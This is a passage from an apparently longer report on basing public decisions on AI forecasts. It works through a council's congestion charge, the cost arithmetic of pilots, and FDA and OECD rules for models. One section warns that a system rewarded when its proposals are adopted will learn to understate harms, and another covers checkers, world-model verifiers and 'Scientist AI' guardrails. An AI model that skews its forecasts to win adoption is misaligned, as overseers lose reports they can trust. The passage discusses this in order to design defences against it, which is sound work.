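|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | At once | Answers that contradict each other | Coherent but wrong beliefs, including confounded forecasts |
| Agreement between models | At once | Mistakes that only some of the models make | Mistakes that all the models share |
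| Surrogate index | After months | Late effects that first change the early indicators | Late effects that arrive by another route, as in CAST |
| Small random sample or trial with AI predictions | As soon as analysts can measure the outcome | Predictions that are too high or too low on average | Rare harms, and anything that happens after the measuring stops |

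## What should be required before a decision relies on a forecast

Suppose the forecasts for design B, the £5 peak-hour charge, have passed every check the council can run in advance. The council still has to decide whether to adopt the charge based on the forecasts or try it out first. There are two main standards for such a decision. Under a *comparative standard*, a forecast is good enough if it beats what the decision-maker would otherwise use. Under a *measurement standard*, no effect counts as established until someone measures it.

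### Better than the alternative

Vivalt writes that randomised trials may remain the gold standard, but decision-makers often have none to draw on. In those cases she argues for the comparative standard, under which AI forecasts only need to improve on human ones. Her results make it plausible that they do, although she didn't test people on the same questions.

Gilbert's argument in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) is most convincing when a decision will be made anyway and the alternative is poor. She recalls more than once watching four men from the same school produce a policy overnight in Downing Street, to be announced the next morning. In another of her examples, the UK Ministry of Justice told prison staff in 2022 to stop calling prisoners "residents". She found no polling on whether the public cared, and no clean causal study of whether the word affects reoffending. She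 thinks officials should have weighed the existing research on labels and made a judgement openly. A trial would have been excessive, because the change cost almost nothing and a second memo could have reversed it.

A forecast can meet the comparative standard and still lead to a worse decision if its greater accuracy makes people bolder. Suppose the council's advisers are right about the effect on shops 60% of the time. The council knows this, so it doesn't adopt a charge. An AI system that is right 70% of the time makes the council confident enough to adopt one, but a 30% chance of being wrong may still be too great a risk when the alternative is no charge. The council should therefore compare the decisions it would make with and without the AI forecast, as well as the accuracy of the two forecasts.

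When many cities rely on the same model, they are also more likely to make the same mistake at once. If 50 cities rely on separate advisers, each with a 10% chance of a serious mistake, about five cities will make one, and the rest can learn from them. If all 50 rely on one model with an 8% chance of the same mistake, the expected number of mistakes falls to four, but there is an 8% chance that all 50 cities make it together. The country might therefore be worse off using the model, even though it is less likely to make a mistake than any of the advisers.

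### Nothing counts until somebody has measured it

A British reform of probation, the supervision of offenders in the community, shows why governments might want a measurement standard like Ma and Zhao's rule that only true evaluations can certify a result. In 2014, the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results. According to Gilbert, the £3.7 billion reform went ahead quickly and without a pilot, over the objections of probation staff. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended did fall slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, which outweighed the improvement. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

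An ordinary six-month pilot could have missed this, because reoffending figures take two years to arrive and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. A pilot might still have revealed that the ministry was paying for a result it couldn't properly measure. Gilbert doesn't estimate what reoffending would have been without the reform, so the reform may not have caused all of the 22% change over time.

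A strict requirement to measure effects before acting would prevent the council from ever learning what its charge does, because somebody has to act on a forecast before there is anything to measure. Leaving the streets as they are also has unmeasured effects. A more workable standard lets a forecast justify the next test but not the final claim. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) examines whether technology companies can use forecasts this way, screening new features with simulated customers before trying them on real ones.

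Organisations that make the same kind of decision many times can also compromise by running trials on only some cases. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* proposes running randomised trials on a sample of advertising campaigns, learning how a campaign's features relate to its measured effect, and using this to predict the effects of other campaigns. The predictions can use data that arrive after a campaign ends, such as how many people bought something after clicking an advertisement. A national government could similarly trial charges in 20 cities and predict their effects in 80 more. The predictions would be less reliable for cities unlike the first 20.

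### When a pilot is worth its cost

The choice between the standards depends mainly on how large the possible harm is, whether the council can undo it, and what it costs to wait. Suppose the charge would be worth £20 million over ten years if it went well. If it drove shops out of the centre it would cost £30 million, because the shops wouldn't return when the council repealed it. The forecast gives this bad outcome a 20% chance. If the council adopts the charge at once, its expected gain is

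$$0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 30 = £10 \text{ million}.$$

A one-year pilot in one district costs £1 million. It also delays the benefits of a good charge, which costs £2 million. If the pilot always reveals a bad charge, which the council then drops, the expected gain is

$$0.8 \times (20 - 2) - 1 = £13.4 \text{ million}.$$

The pilot is therefore worth £3.4 million more than immediate adoption. Real pilots sometimes give the wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of a bad outcome, $L$ the loss it causes, $G$ the gain from a good charge, $D$ the cost of delay and $C$ the cost of the pilot, then a pilot that catches a share $r$ of bad charges and wrongly condemns a share $f$ of good ones adds

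$$p\,r\,L - (1-p)\big[D + f(G-D)\big] - C.$$

Each row below changes one part of the example.

| Change to the example | Value added by the pilot |
|---|---|
| None | £3.4 million |
| Pilot catches 75% of bad charges and condemns 10% of good ones | £0.5 million |
| Delay costs £8 million, because the streets are already dangerous | −£1.4 million |
| Chance of a bad outcome is 5% | −£1.4 million |
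| Council can repeal a bad charge after losing only £3 million | −£2.0 million |

If the council can easily reverse the charge, it should adopt it and watch what happens. If the harm would be large and permanent, the council should usually run the pilot first, provided the pilot is good enough to detect that harm. A one-year pilot would miss most shops that close in the third year, so $r$ could be very low for the outcome that matters most.

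With the original figures and a perfect pilot, the pilot pays for itself if the chance of a bad outcome is above about 9%. The forecast only has to be on the right side of 9%. If the forecast is 5% when the true chance is 20%, the council will skip a pilot worth £3.4 million. So before using a forecast to decide against a pilot, the council should check how often harms have occurred when the system gave them low probabilities.

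Under this arithmetic, a large loss is acceptable if it is unlikely enough. Most people would reject that for some harms, such as deaths among patients who had no say in the decision. The council should set a separate limit for those harms before it calculates an average.

### The FDA's rules for AI in drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes a seven-step approach to evidence from AI models.

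1. The company states the question that the model will help answer.
2. It defines the *context of use*: what the model predicts, how the company will use the output, and what other evidence it will consider.
3. It rates the *model risk*. This combines *model influence*, the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, with *decision consequence*, the harm that a wrong decision could do.
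4. It plans how to establish that the model is credible for this use, ideally in discussion with the FDA.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. The company and the FDA judge whether the model is adequate.

Two invented cases illustrate the ratings. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in hospital. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home after their dose. The model's influence is high because the decision would rely on no other evidence, and the consequence is high because a mistake could kill someone. The model risk is therefore high. Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks from images whether each one contains the right volume. The consequence is high because a mistake could lead to a wrong dose, but the model's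 influence is low because staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch. The model risk is therefore medium.

The company has to document the model's inputs, outputs and structure, and explain why it chose that kind of model. It also describes where the data came from, how people labelled them, and why they suit the intended use. It tests the finished model on data independent of those used to develop it, perhaps from a different clinical trial or health system. It reports confidence intervals for the model's performance and describes how uncertain the predictions are. If people will make decisions with the model's help, the company should test the people and the model together.

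These demands grow with the model risk. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk one it may want everything above and more, with stricter performance criteria. It sets no numerical pass mark. A company whose model falls short can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, put safeguards in place, try another kind of model, or give up that use. The council could add other evidence by running a pilot, so the forecast would no longer decide the matter alone.

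The FDA also wants the test data to resemble the data the model will be used on. For a model that picks the best of thousands of candidates, this arguably requires a selection-aware audit, though the FDA doesn't mention one. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it wouldn't cover the toxicity filters in the antibiotic search.

The guidance isn't binding, and in mid-2026 it was still a draft. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, it draws on more than 500 submissions with AI components and over 800 public comments on an earlier discussion paper. The commissioner and the chief AI officer have since left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports uncertainty about how quickly the agency will proceed, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. In November, the FDA (2026) still listed a regulatory framework for AI among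 its key priorities.

The FDA takes a similar approach to replacing animal tests with computer models and cell cultures. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) explains that the FDA's acceptance of a method in one application is not general approval of the method. A council could apply the same principle: if a model had forecast traffic well in another city, the council would still require evidence that it can forecast shop takings in its own.

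### The OECD's principles for chemical toxicity

The OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, has guidance for models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. Toxicologists call them *(Q)SARs*, short for (quantitative) structure–activity relationships. Since 2004, the OECD has recommended that the developer of such a model provide

- a precise definition of the property it predicts;
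- an unambiguous algorithm;
- the *domain of applicability*, meaning the kinds of chemical for which the model is suitable;
- measures of how well it fits its data and predicts new cases;
- an explanation of the mechanism, if possible.

Regulators found that validating the model was not enough, because a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four checks on each prediction. The assessor asks whether the user entered the right chemical, whether that chemical lies within the model's domain, how reliable the prediction is, and whether the result suits the regulatory purpose.

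The assessor can rate each item's uncertainty as low, medium or high, and gives more weight to critical items. The regulatory purpose determines how much overall uncertainty is acceptable. The same prediction might be good enough for deciding which chemicals to test first but not for declaring a chemical safe without testing it. Predictions of complicated properties, such as harm to a developing fetus, need more documentation than predictions of simple ones, such as whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria.

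Few of the council's designs would pass a strict domain check. If a surrogate was trained on flat charges of £2 to £10, a schedule with twelve hourly prices lies outside its domain, even if every price is below £10. A search moves towards unusual designs, so many of the designs it ranks highest would fail too. A design that fails may still be good, but the council needs other evidence about it.

The OECD allows assessors to check only the model when they screen a whole database and cannot examine each prediction. That is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but each shortlisted prediction then needs its own check, because an error in it may have caused the search to select it.

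The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) adds a form for reporting results that combine several predictions. Some of the framework's experts wanted more guidance on how to measure a model's performance on chemicals it has not seen, but the group left this out because scientists do not agree on a method. A company can therefore complete all the forms and still have little evidence of how the model would perform on an unfamiliar chemical.

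### What governments ask of their own forecasts

Governments tend to ask less of forecasts in their own policy analysis. The *Aqua Book*, the UK government's guide to analysis, first published in 2015, tells officials to match their checks to the stakes and explain the uncertainty. It also separates the roles of commissioning an analysis, carrying it out and assuring its quality. These rules are sensible for any model, but they don't address a search through thousands of AI-generated options.

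A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep people in charge. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system that decides who receives a benefit fits this definition better than one that forecasts a new benefit's effects, although a bad forecast could affect more people.

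A drug company has to convince an outside regulator before it sells a drug, whereas outside scrutiny of a policy often comes late. Gilbert notes that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in 2016 that the payment model for probation could not work, two years after the reform was launched. Under the FDA's scheme, the forecast for that reform would have rated high on both influence and consequence, the former because there was no pilot, so the ministry would have needed much stronger evidence for it.

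### Separate systems for proposing, forecasting and checking

An AI system that both proposes a charge and forecasts its side effects is assessing its own proposal. If its developer rewards it when the council adopts its proposals, training will favour forecasts that understate the harm. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested organising AI more like an institution than a single agent. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose, and other systems carry out limited tasks. The congestion-charge city could divide the work as follows.

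| Task | Who does it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Propose designs | Search system | Gets no reward for adoption |
| List side effects | Language models, shopkeepers, bus drivers, cleaners | Nobody removes an effect because only one source named it |
| Forecast effects | Separate system | Its developer scores it only on measured outcomes |
| Look for errors | Another developer's system and outside experts | They see only the shortlist |
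| Set limits and choose | Council | It sets the limits before it sees the forecasts |
| Measure results | Analysts who did none of the above | They publish the results either way |

The list should also include the people who will deliver the policy. In Gilbert's view, anyone working directly in probation could have explained why the reform would fail.

Even when the checker is separate from the forecaster, a search can still find designs whose harm the forecaster underestimates. The checker should therefore review only the shortlist, so that the search can't use the checker's results to favor designs whose harm the checker also misses.

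An independent check is less effective when the checker shares the forecaster's mistakes. Suppose the checker catches 80% of the harms the forecaster misses, so 20% get through. If it instead always misses half of those harms and catches 80% of the rest, 60% get through. Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistakes, so a checker that works differently, such as a traffic simulation or a panel of bus drivers, may add more than a second language model.

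People also have to review the forecasts. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes an FDA official as saying that an expert in a drug manufacturer's quality unit must clear any recommendation from an AI agent before anyone acts on it. The article notes that nobody has said how thorough the review must be, and that reviewing everything would remove much of the benefit of using AI. With 200 possible side effects for each of 1,000 designs, the council would have 200,000 forecasts to clear. Officials could realistically review the ten main effects of each of ten shortlisted designs.

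### Checking a proposal against a world model

A checker can also work from an explicit model of how the city behaves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that an action meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it does, assuming the world model is right.

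For the council, the world model could combine the traffic simulation with equations for how shoppers and landlords respond. The specification might require at least a 97% probability that no more than 3% of the shops close within five years. The verifier would reject any design that didn't meet this requirement, however the search found it. People could inspect the equations and argue about them, which they can't do with the internal workings of a language model.

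An obvious objection is that the world model may be wrong, in which case the proof says nothing reliable about the city. Bengio and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a *Scientist AI*, which has no goals of its own and only tries to explain what it observes. It keeps many possible explanations, each with a probability, instead of settling on one. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another system's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. For a design $d$ and possible world models $m$,

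$$P(\text{harm} \mid d) = \sum_m P(\text{harm} \mid d, m)\,P(m \mid \text{data}).$$

Suppose the system considers three explanations of how shops react to a charge.

| Explanation | Probability that it is right | Chance of harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers switch to buses | 70% | 1% |
| Some shoppers go elsewhere | 25% | 5% |
| Landlords expect decline and stop renewing leases | 5% | 60% |

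The overall chance of harm is 0.7% + 1.25% + 3% = 4.95%, so a guardrail with a limit of 3% would block the charge. Most of the risk comes from the least likely explanation. A system that considered only the most likely one would report a 1% chance of harm and approve the charge.

But the method works only if a person or the system has identified the third explanation, the one involving the landlords. Without it, the estimate falls to about 2.1% and the charge passes. A specification has the same weakness, because it cannot rule out a harm that nobody has written into it.

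The council has partial answers to this. It could keep some probability for explanations that nobody has proposed, although any figure would be a guess. It could require a design to pass under every plausible world model, but with enough pessimistic models, no design would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe fallback when the world stops behaving as the model predicts. This is a good answer for slow harms that the council can undo, but less so for fast or permanent ones.

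Such guarantees seem most realistic for machines when engineers know the physics. Even there, testing can be difficult, as Yang and colleagues found with their aircraft wings. No comparable equations describe how landlords behave. In 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, but no one has yet shown that the approach works for decisions like the council's. For now, an explicit world model is probably more useful to a council for exposing its assumptions than for guaranteeing a result.

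### Adopting a charge in stages

Before the pilot, the council should file a dated forecast for each effect, with an interval and the figure it expects if there is no charge. Councillors, officials and shopkeepers should write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's. Without these forecasts, nobody can later tell whether the AI met the comparative standard.

Harford gives another reason for people to make forecasts themselves. He argues that much of the value of a planning exercise comes from experts and decision-makers thinking through the possibilities together, and that people who only read the AI's answer miss this, just as someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. He also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.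 That could help a council divided over the charge.

The pilot needs a comparison district with no charge, and the council should make the pilot cheap to end. It could rent the cameras instead of buying them, and avoid long contracts like those the Ministry of Justice paid £467 million to leave.

The council should also decide in advance which results would make it stop the pilot, because its members will find it harder to agree once they have defended the charge in public. Suppose the forecast is that takings will fall by 3% relative to the comparison district, and each month's measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the council stops the pilot whenever a monthly figure shows a loss of more than 6%, a charge that performs exactly as forecast has a 7% chance of triggering a stop in any given month and about a 34% chance over six months, assuming the monthly errors are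 independent. With a threshold of 8%, the chance of a false alarm over six months is below 4%, and a real loss of 10% would still cross the threshold in 84% of months. A real loss of 6% could go undetected for months, so the council should set a second threshold for the six-month average, which has a standard error of 0.8 points.

Thresholds work only for effects that somebody has listed. To find others, analysts can compare the two districts on records the city already keeps, such as ambulance response times, school attendance and empty shops. A language model can sort residents' complaints into themes and pick out those more common in the pilot district. With hundreds of records and themes, some differences will arise by chance, so analysts should check each one against the next few months of data before acting on it. They should also talk to people who rarely complain to the council, such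 as the cleaners who drive in at five in the morning.

If the pilot goes well, the council can extend the charge one district at a time and keep measuring until the slowest important effect has had time to appear. The forecasting system needs monitoring too. The FDA advises manufacturers to track the performance of models in use and to decide beforehand what would trigger new tests. A new version of the system or a large new shopping centre would be a good reason for the council to test the system again.

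At the end of each stage, analysts should compare the filed forecasts with the results and work out what caused each large miss. If nobody listed the effect, the council needs to consult more widely next time. If the forecast got the size of the effect wrong, the analysts can adjust the next one. If takings also fell in the comparison district, the forecaster may have misjudged the economy rather than the effect of the charge. If the council promised extra buses to protect the shops but never provided them, a more accurate model of shoppers would not have prevented the miss.
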